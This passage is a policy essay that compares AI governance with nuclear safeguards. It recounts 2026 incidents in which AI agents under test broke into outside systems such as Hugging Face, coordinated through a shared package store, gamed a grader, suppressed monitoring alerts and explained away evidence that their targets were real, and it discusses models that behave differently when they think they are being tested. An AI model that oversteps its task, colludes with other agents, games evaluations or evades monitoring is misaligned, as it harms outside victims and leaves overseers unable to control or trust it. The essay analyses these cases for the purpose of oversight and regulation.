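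The history of PALs suggests one way to overcome that objection. The American armed forces stopped resisting the locks once they saw that they could disperse locked weapons to more places, where an enemy would find them harder to destroy, and still control their use. A company might accept locks on its agents for a similar reason, if the locks let it give the agents work it would not otherwise trust them with.

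## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents, and whether anyone decided on them

In 2026 several organisations discovered that AI agents they were testing had broken into outsiders' computers, or tried to, without anyone having decided that they should. The harm was small, but the incidents are the best evidence so far on whether AI fits the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

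In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Two detailed accounts came out on 26 August, a technical report by OpenAI and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR evaluates AI systems, and two of its staff wrote the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

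The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to break in and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag". To measure the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking in its products. It ran the agents in sandboxes, computing environments designed to keep them off the open internet. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which worked for days. About 95 per cent of those involved in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

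Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. They noticed that they shared an internal store of software packages with other agents and began leaving messages there. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on this improvised message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face.

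By both METR's and OpenAI's accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic grader would read the record of their work and fail anyone who had obtained a flag improperly. They hoped to find material on Hugging Face that would reveal how the grader worked. METR looked at 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classed this as the main motive of about 60, and a search for solutions or other agents' records as the main motive of about 30. OpenAI's account emphasizes the search for solutions. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never installed the check that worried the agents, so they could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

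Agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. The reasoning that the models wrote out before acting shows that many recognised the attack as outside their task. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one wrote. Another noted the same thing but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack. One agent decided not to take part. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

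OpenAI had received warnings. In late May an internal team saw agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic knocked out the software store. Responders found that someone or something had taken administrator control of the store. They took it offline and fixed the weakness they had found, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

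OpenAI did not stop the attack. A large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI's staff did not find evidence that its own agents might be the attackers until 20 July, after an alarm about agents moving through OpenAI's research systems. They then halted ExploitGym, and by 25 July they had stopped all training and running of the research model. On 29 July they shut down another version from the same family.

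This was a loss of control, but the operators failed to stop the agents because they did not know what was happening, not because the agents resisted an order to stop.

METR acknowledges weaknesses in its evidence. Its team had six days on site, and OpenAI chose the period it examined and could remove non-public information. The records were so long that the team relied on AI agents to read most of them. The agents reading the records ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR could not rule out that they had misled it. The number of agents on the board is therefore more reliable than the classification of their motives, which nobody had time to check in detail.

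### Anthropic's four cases

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases at the end of July, and staff found a fourth in August. All four came from exercises, built by the outside contractor Irregular, in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional organisation's machine and find a flag. Anthropic told Claude in the instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The instructions also set no limits on where Claude could look.

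In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach the fictional company, found the real one and broke in, and accessed several hundred rows of its data. The model acknowledged in its reasoning that the company was real but treated it as part of the exercise.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real and had nothing to do with the exercise. Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the record of that run, and most of the time it kept attacking, so it may have stopped by chance. In the fourth case, from January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not find a way to abandon its task. Anthropic has studied this case less closely.

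Claude Mythos 5 behaved worst. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that on the real internet this would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was a simulation, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026.

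In July, Anthropic judged the cases "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (a harness is the software around a model). It withdrew that judgement in September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When researchers re-ran Mythos 5 with clearer signs that the internet was real, its behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable.

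The company now faults the models for biased reasoning, which means reading the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and for recklessness, a willingness to risk harm for a narrow task. It found no attempt at concealment, no cooperation between agents and no goal beyond the exercise. It still calls the configuration error the immediate cause.

### British, Meta and Google tests

The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine test of hacking ability. On 28 July, staff noticed unusual data leaving their systems, and they found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During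 Testing*. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and the institute knows of no real harm.

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and disabled some of the safeguards that their makers had built in. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the institute also had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

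### Comparing the cases with nuclear accidents and errors

Nuclear specialists separate deliberate, accidental, unauthorised and mistaken use. The better-documented AI cases fall roughly as follows.

| Case | What people decided | What nobody decided | Nearest nuclear kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | To test hacking with the filters off, and to resume after a compromise | That agents should band together and attack Hugging Face | Unauthorised |
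| Claude Opus 4.7 | To run an exercise against a fictional company | That a real company should be the target | Mistaken |
| Claude Mythos 5 | To run an exercise with no stated limits | That real systems should receive malicious software | Between mistaken and unauthorised |
| Anthropic's research model | To run an exercise with no stated limits | That the model should search the internet for a victim | Mistaken |
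| AISI's tests | To give agents open internet access without a list of forbidden acts | That agents should act against real people | Unauthorised, though nobody had stated the limits |

None of these break-ins was deliberate use. Anthropic's open connection fits accidental use, since it was the sort of fault that engineers try to remove from bombs. But the connection only made harm possible. The Claude models then worked for between 10 and 34 hours, choosing targets and trying other routes when one failed.

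The Hugging Face attack is better described as unauthorised use than as a malfunction, because the agents recognised the limits of their task and went past them, as a rogue crew might. But the locks and screening that guard a nuclear weapon against a rogue officer depend on the officer and the weapon being separate, and in this attack the agents were both.

The Claude cases resemble mistaken use in one respect, because the models acted on false information from Anthropic. But Anthropic had authorised an attack on a simulation, and nobody had the authority to order one on the real company. Mythos 5 also had good evidence that it was on the real internet and explained it away, whereas the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a false alarm.

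### Three readings of who acted

#### Negligent operators

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, says the attack on Hugging Face was "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). Ross McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, is less severe but also focuses on the people in charge. McKerchar calls the OpenAI case more a story about containment than about an attacker, and thinks long-established security basics still decide how such cases turn out.

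Much evidence supports this. OpenAI's staff saw alarms in May, June and July and let the tests continue or resume. ExploitGym's creators had themselves estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets could not be broken in the intended way. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as planned. OpenAI's preliminary experiments also suggest that the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial coding product reduce attempts to compromise out-of-bounds systems to less than one per cent of the usual rate.

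If this reading is right, governments need rules for operators, similar to those for nuclear power stations. An operator would have to prove that a test site is sealed, monitor it continuously, stop the test if something goes wrong, and pay for damage to outsiders.

Negligence does not explain why models behave so differently under the same conditions. Anthropic built a simulated exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31 per cent and Claude Sonnet 5 in 12 per cent. Anthropic warns that these rates are probably too high, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models that did harm also correctly judged that the setting was fake. Still, one operator ran the same test on all of them, so the nearly sevenfold difference between the highest and lowest rates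 must come largely from the models.

#### The system itself

An investigator who worked with METR calls the incident "a major warning shot" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. The case for treating the attack as the agents' own act is that no instruction mentioned Hugging Face. Agents picked the target, assigned one another work and settled conflicts. Some agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, so that others could learn about the grader. A few raised ethical objections, which seldom changed what they did.

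If this reading is right, regulators would need rules about the model as well as the place where it runs. They might require tests of how a model behaves when its task is impossible, or withdraw a model that behaves badly. They would also want to know what caused the behaviour. METR has proposed independent investigations that would try to trace misconduct to particular training runs, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such an investigation could take months and would need deep access to the developer.

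But a system can act without having an aim of its own. Claude was trying to finish its exercise, and the Hugging Face agents were trying to get a passing grade for themselves and their peers. People provided both the exercise and the training.

#### Shared responsibility

OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reported. OpenAI's technical report shows how its training had taught the behavior that led to the incident. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a flaw, copied the original and was rewarded. Such cheating became more common during the training that contributed to the research model, as did attempts to probe systems that were off limits.

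Anthropic's equivalent was a choice between two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained on deliberately impossible tasks, where the only rewarded response was to accept failure. The other was not, and it had also learned to ask fewer unnecessary questions. The two scored about equally well on the safety tests of the time, and Anthropic released the second, which staff found more usable. The company now thinks that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably helped make Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. The people who made that choice were considering convenience, not whether to attack anyone.

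Rules based on shared responsibility would put duties on whoever trains a model and whoever builds or runs the test. Each of them can then blame the others. Anthropic says it is approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, but a law cannot count on every firm doing that.

Shared responsibility fits the causes best, since the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins required both a weak barrier and a badly trained model. The three readings disagree about who should pay and what to repair, but the choice between them matters less for the assumption that states decide when a weapon is used. On all three, the last human decisions were to train, test and resume. Even Bonta's account includes no decision to attack Hugging Face, because negligence causes harm that nobody decided on.

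### How far the evidence goes

These incidents did little damage compared with what nuclear arrangements were built to prevent. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). No agent attacked a military target, and there are no reports that anyone was hurt. None of the Claude models in Anthropic's first three cases copied itself out of its test environment. The cases show that agents can cause harm without an order, but not whether they could do so on the scale of a war.

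The setting was also unusual, because the testers had told the agents to hack something and had removed the filters that customers' models have. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks for a cyberattack.

Some of OpenAI's evidence suggests otherwise. The first attempt it traced, on 8 May, came from an agent assigned to fill in a spreadsheet. The agent could not open some linked files, so it tried to break through the software store to reach the internet. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

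One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews records afterwards, flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it could not read the model's reasoning, but only about 1 per cent when it could, because it accepted the model's talk of a simulation.

### What companies and governments did

OpenAI removed the shared software store from its research environment and began to rebuild its defences. It paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), a central system can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Such a system would have helped in July only if somebody had given the order, and OpenAI did not discover its part in the attack until nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines.

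Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, some of its riskier training. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it now asks testers to confirm before they begin that the sandbox is sealed and the task solvable, and to run a monitor that ends any exercise that leaves its limits. It also asks them to phrase those limits as orders, because "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" would then be false, and the model may reason from it.

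On 16 November California sued OpenAI in a state court. The complaint alleges that the company misled the public about its safety practices and that its conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with rights a whole community shares. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 to the public. The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, surrender any profits from those practices, and pay penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. For a company of OpenAI's size, the ordered changes would probably matter much more than the penalties.

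OpenAI replied that California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair complaint about the choice of defendant, but it is a weaker defence against the claim that the attack was foreseeable, because OpenAI could have expected a problem that every laboratory knows about.

No government appears to have treated any of these incidents as a matter between states. California is using consumer and nuisance law against a company, as it might after a chemical leak. The British case came closest to being a matter between states, because a government body was running the agents. International law generally holds a state responsible for what its own agencies do, even when officials exceed their instructions, but there is no sign that another government complained.

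This calm may be largely due to who the victims were. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and the two companies did not connect it with OpenAI until 20 July. If the agents had broken into a foreign defence ministry, its government would have spent those days guessing which state had ordered the attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists war and loss of control as separate dangers of a race for advanced AI. But loss of control could lead to war if the victim of a break-in that nobody ordered believed a rival government was behind it.

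## An inspection agency for AI modelled on the IAEA

The most popular idea borrowed from nuclear history is an international agency that would inspect advanced AI as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites. Part of its appeal is that governments that cannot tell who is behind a break-in would have somebody neutral to ask. But IAEA inspectors look specifically for nuclear material that a state has taken for a bomb, and they time their visits by how long the state would need to make one.

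### How the IAEA checks a country

Under IAEA safeguards, a country without nuclear weapons first tells the agency how much nuclear material it has and where. It has to keep national accounts that cover private companies' plants as well as its own. It must also give the agency the design of a new plant as soon as it decides to build one, so that inspectors can visit during construction and compare the building with the drawings.

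The next step is accounting, which the IAEA likens to auditing a bank. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the reports that the government has sent, then count and measure what is actually there. For any period, the sum is

MUF = (B + X − Y) − E

where B is the material in the plant at the start, X is what came in, Y is what went out and E is what the plant holds at the end. MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". In a store of sealed fuel rods it should be zero. In a plant that handles powders and liquids it rarely is, because some material sticks to the pipes and no scale is perfect, so inspectors have to decide how large a gap is suspicious. In the 2001 edition of its *Safeguards Glossary*, the IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of 5 per cent or less. Its "high" setting gives a 90 per cent chance of noticing a real loss, and its "low" setting gives 20 per cent.

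The IAEA uses seals and cameras to monitor sites between visits. Once inspectors have counted the contents of a container, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it since. Some instruments also send measurements to the IAEA with no inspector present.

Routine inspections may be scheduled or made at short notice, but inspectors may visit only agreed points in a plant. Many countries have also signed an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. According to the IAEA's overview, inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site for another inspection, and they can swab surfaces for traces of nuclear material. Governments added these powers after discovering in the 1990s that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, which inspections of its declared sites had missed.

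The IAEA repeats this cycle every year and ends it with a formal conclusion about each country, according to its *Safeguards explained*. The IAEA cannot punish anyone itself. If a country has broken its agreement, the IAEA's Board of Governors can report it to the UN Security Council, according to a guide from the US Department of Energy (2021). The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) lists five countries that the Board has reported: Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

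The five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers face much lighter inspection than other countries. They offer selected civilian sites for inspection and may later withdraw material from it, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The five include the United States and China, which control most of the world's advanced computing. An AI agency with the same rules would therefore inspect the two countries that matter most for AI only at sites they chose to offer.

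### Why the goal is a month

Inspectors cannot be everywhere, so the IAEA has to decide how much missing nuclear material matters and how soon it must notice the loss. The 2022 edition of its glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which a country might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for manufacturing losses. The IAEA also estimates how long a country would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a bomb.

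| Form of the material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | As above | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same, inside used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium with less than 20 per cent uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

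The detection goals come from the 2001 edition and apply to countries where the IAEA has not ruled out undeclared material. The conversion times are deliberately pessimistic. They assume that the country already has the workshops, has practised on a substitute metal and has built and tested the rest of the bomb.

The IAEA's detection goals roughly follow the conversion times so that other governments have time to react. If a country diverts low-enriched uranium that it needs nine months to convert for use in a weapon, and inspectors notice after four, other governments have five months for diplomacy, sanctions or force.

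Inspections may give no warning before pure plutonium metal is made into bomb parts. A government that took 8 kilograms of the metal the day after an inspection could have the parts in ten days, and the next inspection might be three weeks later. The IAEA asks only that detection times correspond "approximately" to conversion times. Its system can still have some deterrent effect, because a government about to break a treaty has to consider that it may be found out within weeks, probably before it has a usable arsenal. The system therefore depends on governments weighing this risk, and usually also on a delay between taking the material and doing harm with it.

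### Who has asked for an AI version

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. They proposed that any project above a certain level of capability or computing power should answer to an international authority, with smaller models exempt. The authority could inspect systems, demand audits, test whether models met safety standards, limit how widely companies deployed them, and set security requirements. Tracking chips and electricity would help it find the projects. Companies could begin by adopting parts of the scheme voluntarily, and individual countries could then require them.

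This authority would be considerably stronger than the IAEA, which can report a country but cannot tell it how to run a power station.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, backed an IAEA-like agency for AI in 2023 (Afina and Lewis, *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, 2023). Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, seems less keen on the comparison. In July 2026, as the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, he told RIA Novosti, a Russian state news agency, that he was no great supporter of what some people call AI governance. He asked how anyone could put what was happening in Russia, China and the United States into one bag and pretend to govern it. The agency's headline, *Гросси выступил против глобального контроля над искусственным интеллектом* (2026), or "Grossi came out against global control over artificial intelligence", is stronger than his quoted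 words. He also called for some common criteria and for working with the leading companies, as the IAEA works with the Russian nuclear corporation Rosatom, to get "certain minimum guarantees".

Politicians still compare AI to nuclear weapons. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) is based on a September interview with Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga had nominated to succeed Guterres. According to Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), a fuller account in Lithuanian, she said that a third world war would now bring a threat from AI as well as from nuclear weapons, and that the United States and China should cooperate on AI instead of competing. She spoke of regulation but did not propose an agency.

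Guterres himself has moved some way from the IAEA model and now proposes a framework without a corps of inspectors. On 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, he asked governments to develop this framework for managing AI's risks "within the next year", with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists its elements, including shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to do these things.

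The next day he told the Security Council that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held those industries to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). This compares AI to nuclear reactors instead of bombs, which suits AI systems that can act without orders.

The framework may not exist by the end of 2027. An AFP report in The Express Tribune calls international regulation little more than a pipe dream while the United States and China compete for the lead in AI. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

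### The usual objections

In *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence*, the nonproliferation specialist Ian Stewart (2023) argued that the world was not ready for an AI inspectorate. He thought that states act together only once they agree that a threat is credible and agree on what it is. Everyone could see how nuclear weapons might destroy the world, he argued, but nobody had yet established how AI might.

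Agreement that the threat is credible has grown. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel warned that AI could cause catastrophic harm, "either on its own or due to malicious users", as Johnson reported in *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Stewart's point about definition has held up better. An IAEA inspector knows that 8 kilograms of missing plutonium is serious, but AI has no equivalent figure. An agency could use OpenAI's threshold of capability or computing power to decide which projects to visit, but not what to look for there.

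Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis, then both writing for the think tank Chatham House, objected that AI is poorly suited to inspection. Nuclear weapons need special materials, which inspectors can detect from tiny traces. AI is mostly software with many ordinary uses, and open release makes it even harder to contain. They preferred to borrow from the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets products onto the market in stages, and from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate science.

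Their objection is strong against inspecting finished models, but weaker against inspecting the hardware used to make them. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI whom Altman and his co-authors thanked in their 2023 post, thinks chips are easier to monitor than nuclear supplies. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, he points out that only one company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines and only one, TSMC, dominates chip production, whereas nine countries have nuclear weapons. His agency would know where the largest data centres were, check that chips were not going missing and that nobody was carrying model weights out on a thumb drive, and audit the most powerful systems against a set of standards. It would also need a reputation for caring only about the facts.

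Akash Wasil, a researcher on AI and national security, finds in *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (2024) that the IAEA and the body that verifies the ban on chemical weapons both depend on the great powers to enforce what inspectors find. In 2021 the chemical weapons body found that Syria had broken the ban and suspended Syria's privileges, but Russia could veto any tougher measure in the Security Council. In 2024 the United States determined that Russian troops had used chemical weapons in Ukraine. Russia lost its seat on the body's governing council and faced American sanctions, but the body did not open an official investigation of its own.

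Both of the leading AI powers are permanent members of the UN Security Council. If an AI agency reported violations to the Council, the states most likely to commit them would vote on their own punishment.

### What happened after inspectors caught Iran

Iran is the fullest test of what inspection can achieve. Informers revealed its secret nuclear work in the early 2000s, IAEA inspectors confirmed that it had broken its obligations, and the agency's Board reported it to the Security Council, which imposed sanctions. The sanctions led to negotiations and a 2015 agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, under which Iran cut back its programme and accepted extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The negotiators aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other governments would have that long to respond if it broke the deal. Wasil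 emphasises the role of politics in this case, because the first Trump administration substantially weakened the agreement by withdrawing the United States in 2018 and reimposing sanctions.

Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and attacked Iran again in 2026. Brundage, writing during the bombing, notes that hardly anyone doubted the IAEA's main findings about Iran. The inspectors had done their job, but they had no answer for what to do about a country that might not want to follow the rules.

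Brundage also notes that although inspectors can measure large-scale uranium enrichment fairly well, the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about whether the findings meant Iran had decided to build a weapon. He calls this the last mile problem and expects AI to have one too. Tracking the ten largest data centres may be quite feasible, but tracking the top thousand would be very hard. It may also be hard to learn whether a company has quietly switched off a safety feature that was slowing its research.

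Nobody could verify whether Iran's leaders had decided to build a bomb. But everyone agreed that a bomb would come only if they chose to build one, and for more than twenty years diplomats tried to influence that choice with offers and threats. An AI inspection agency would face a different problem if a system started doing harm by itself, because there might be no decision for anyone to discover or change.

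### What the inspectors would find

If an AI agency with the IAEA's methods had existed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI would have declared its chips, models and programme of hacking tests. Inspectors would have accounted for all the chips. The weights were where OpenAI said they were, and OpenAI had meant to run the test. In the accounting equation, material unaccounted for (MUF) would have been zero throughout the attack.

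A supporter of the agency could reply that safeguards do not depend on anyone's motives. When the IAEA works out how a country might get a bomb, it explicitly makes no judgement about whether the country intends to. A check for missing plutonium works the same way whoever took it. By the same reasoning, an agency that looked for missing chips or escaped weights would notice them whether a spy, an employee or the AI itself was responsible.

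This reply is fair and covers one important danger, that a system might copy itself out of the building. Accounting can reveal that plutonium has left a plant because some is missing, but it would not catch a copied model because the original is still there. Inspectors would have to monitor outgoing data instead. Even perfect monitoring of the weights would have missed the Hugging Face attack, because the agents did their damage from inside OpenAI's research environment, without taking their weights anywhere.

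Timing is an even bigger difficulty. The IAEA's strictest goal is to notice the loss of a significant quantity within one month. If an inspector visited an AI laboratory once every 30 days (720 hours) and an incident started at a random moment, the chance of a visit falling during the incident would be the incident's length divided by 720 hours. The runs in which Claude models broke into real systems lasted between 10 and 34 hours, which gives a chance of between 1 and 5 per cent. OpenAI's agents were running commands on Hugging Face's machines for about two days, which gives about 7 per cent.

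The inspector might still find evidence afterwards, on average about two weeks after the attack started, which would meet the nuclear goal of detection within one month. OpenAI took nine days to find out that its own agents were the attackers, also well within a month, but by then the attack had been over for a week.

The goal works for uranium because someone who has taken low-enriched uranium still needs months to convert it into something that can hurt anybody. An AI agent that goes beyond its task needs no conversion, because the forbidden act and the harm are often the same act. C is then zero, so the warning C − D is always negative, and better inspectors can only bring it closer to zero.

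Brundage thinks the AI equivalent of the year that negotiators wanted for Iran might be hours, minutes or seconds for some changes, though he admits that the most dangerous activities might take months and that nobody knows yet. Months is quite plausible for a government that secretly trains a model in breach of a treaty. It would need a great many chips for a long time, and monthly inspections might well catch it. The IAEA's methods suit this case because a state makes the choice and there is a delay before the result. They are much less suited to a system that misbehaves while a company is lawfully training it or using it internally for ordinary work.

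An agency could shorten D by watching continuously. The IAEA already uses instruments that report to it without an inspector on site, but these track nuclear material, which moves through a plant slowly and in ways that physicists understand. A live monitor of an AI laboratory would have to follow what thousands of agents were doing, judge whether it was permitted, and be able to stop them. Companies and governments would both worry about letting a foreign inspector see the companies' most valuable secrets. OpenAI's new halt system shows that the means exist, but the IAEA has never been able to switch off a member's reactors itself.

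Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants something smaller. At the November summit she agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a foreign company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of buying them. Such a switch could protect Barbados from an AI service misbehaving on the country's networks, but not from an agent breaking in from a laboratory elsewhere, as happened to Hugging Face.

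Brundage suggests that AI systems might do much of the monitoring, since they will become better auditors as AI becomes more capable. METR already had to rely on one of the models it was investigating to read the records of the Hugging Face attack. Members of an international agency would need to trust its AI auditors at least as much as they now trust Geiger counters.

### Uranium does not react to inspection

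Inspectors have always expected governments to cheat. The IAEA's glossary lists ways to do it, such as borrowing material from another plant during an inspection, replacing real fuel with dummy fuel, falsifying records and blocking access. But the material itself does not behave differently when it is tested. A sample has the same isotopes in the IAEA's laboratory as it had in the plant, and the people who hid the rest cannot change them.

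An AI system may behave differently because it is being inspected. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, told the Geneva meeting in July that tests had shown advanced models to be capable of deceiving people and of understanding "when they are being tested". *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that this affects test results. Researchers from OpenAI and the evaluation organisation Apollo Research trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding relevant information. For the model o3, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But in their written reasoning the models sometimes remarked that this was probably a test, and the researchers found that being aware of the test made the models take fewer covert actions,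 which explained part of the apparent improvement.

The 2026 incidents provide evidence that a laboratory experiment cannot, because nobody had set them up to study awareness. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face largely to learn how their test was graded. An inspection agency for AI could face similar attempts by the systems it inspects, a problem the IAEA does not have with nuclear material.

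A model that thinks it is being tested does not always behave better. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems after concluding that they were simulated. A test can therefore mislead in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks an inspector is present, or badly because it thinks nothing it does is real.

Suppose a test would expose a dangerous model 90 per cent of the time, like the IAEA's "high" setting, but the model recognises the test in three cases out of four and behaves perfectly whenever it does. The test will then expose the model only 22.5 per cent of the time, which is close to the IAEA's "low" setting. Repeating the test may not help as much as it does with uranium, because a model that recognises a test once will probably recognise it again. The agency would need to keep inventing tests that the model could not tell from ordinary work.

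Even if a government and its companies cooperated fully, inspectors could still reach a wrong conclusion because the AI system itself gave them false answers during testing. The IAEA's method rests on the assumption that any cheating is done by people.

### What such an agency could still do

Counting chips is the part of the IAEA model that carries over best to AI, because it does not depend on who decides to do harm. McNamara (2024), in *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, suggests that governments could track the chips used for training much as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, though he warns that many AI technologies are easy to copy once somebody has paid to invent them. A chip register would also have a use that the IAEA's accounts don't have. If an AI system acting by itself escaped its operator's control, officials could use the register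 to find the large data centres capable of running it and the people to contact there.

Common standards also carry over to AI, provided they cover where a model runs as well as how it behaves in a test. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026), Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and deploy the most advanced AI. The IAEA's checks of plant design are a good pattern. Inspectors see the plans before any nuclear material arrives and return to make sure nobody has altered the building. An AI inspector could similarly examine a test site before a run begins, confirm that it has no route to the internet, and seal the connection. An inspector with a checklist would probably have noticed the open connection in Anthropic's exercises. This inspection also avoids the awareness problem, because a network cable works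 the same way whether or not anyone is examining it.

Such rules would be closer to the IAEA's safety work than to its safeguards. Brundage credits the agency with helping to prevent another accident on the scale of Chernobyl, which is a little generous, since the 2011 Fukushima disaster received the same top rating on the international scale of nuclear accidents. Still, the IAEA's safety work has always dealt with unintended harm, and a regulator of AI agents can learn much from it.

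The IAEA also handles incident reporting. When the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station noticed the radiation before the Soviet government had told anyone. Within months, governments agreed a convention that obliges them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that could affect other countries. The IAEA's Incident and Emergency Centre now passes on these reports and arranges help, and Wasil thinks a similar body could do this for AI. Reports need only cover what happened and who is in danger, so the arrangement works equally well for accidents, attacks and systems that act on their own.

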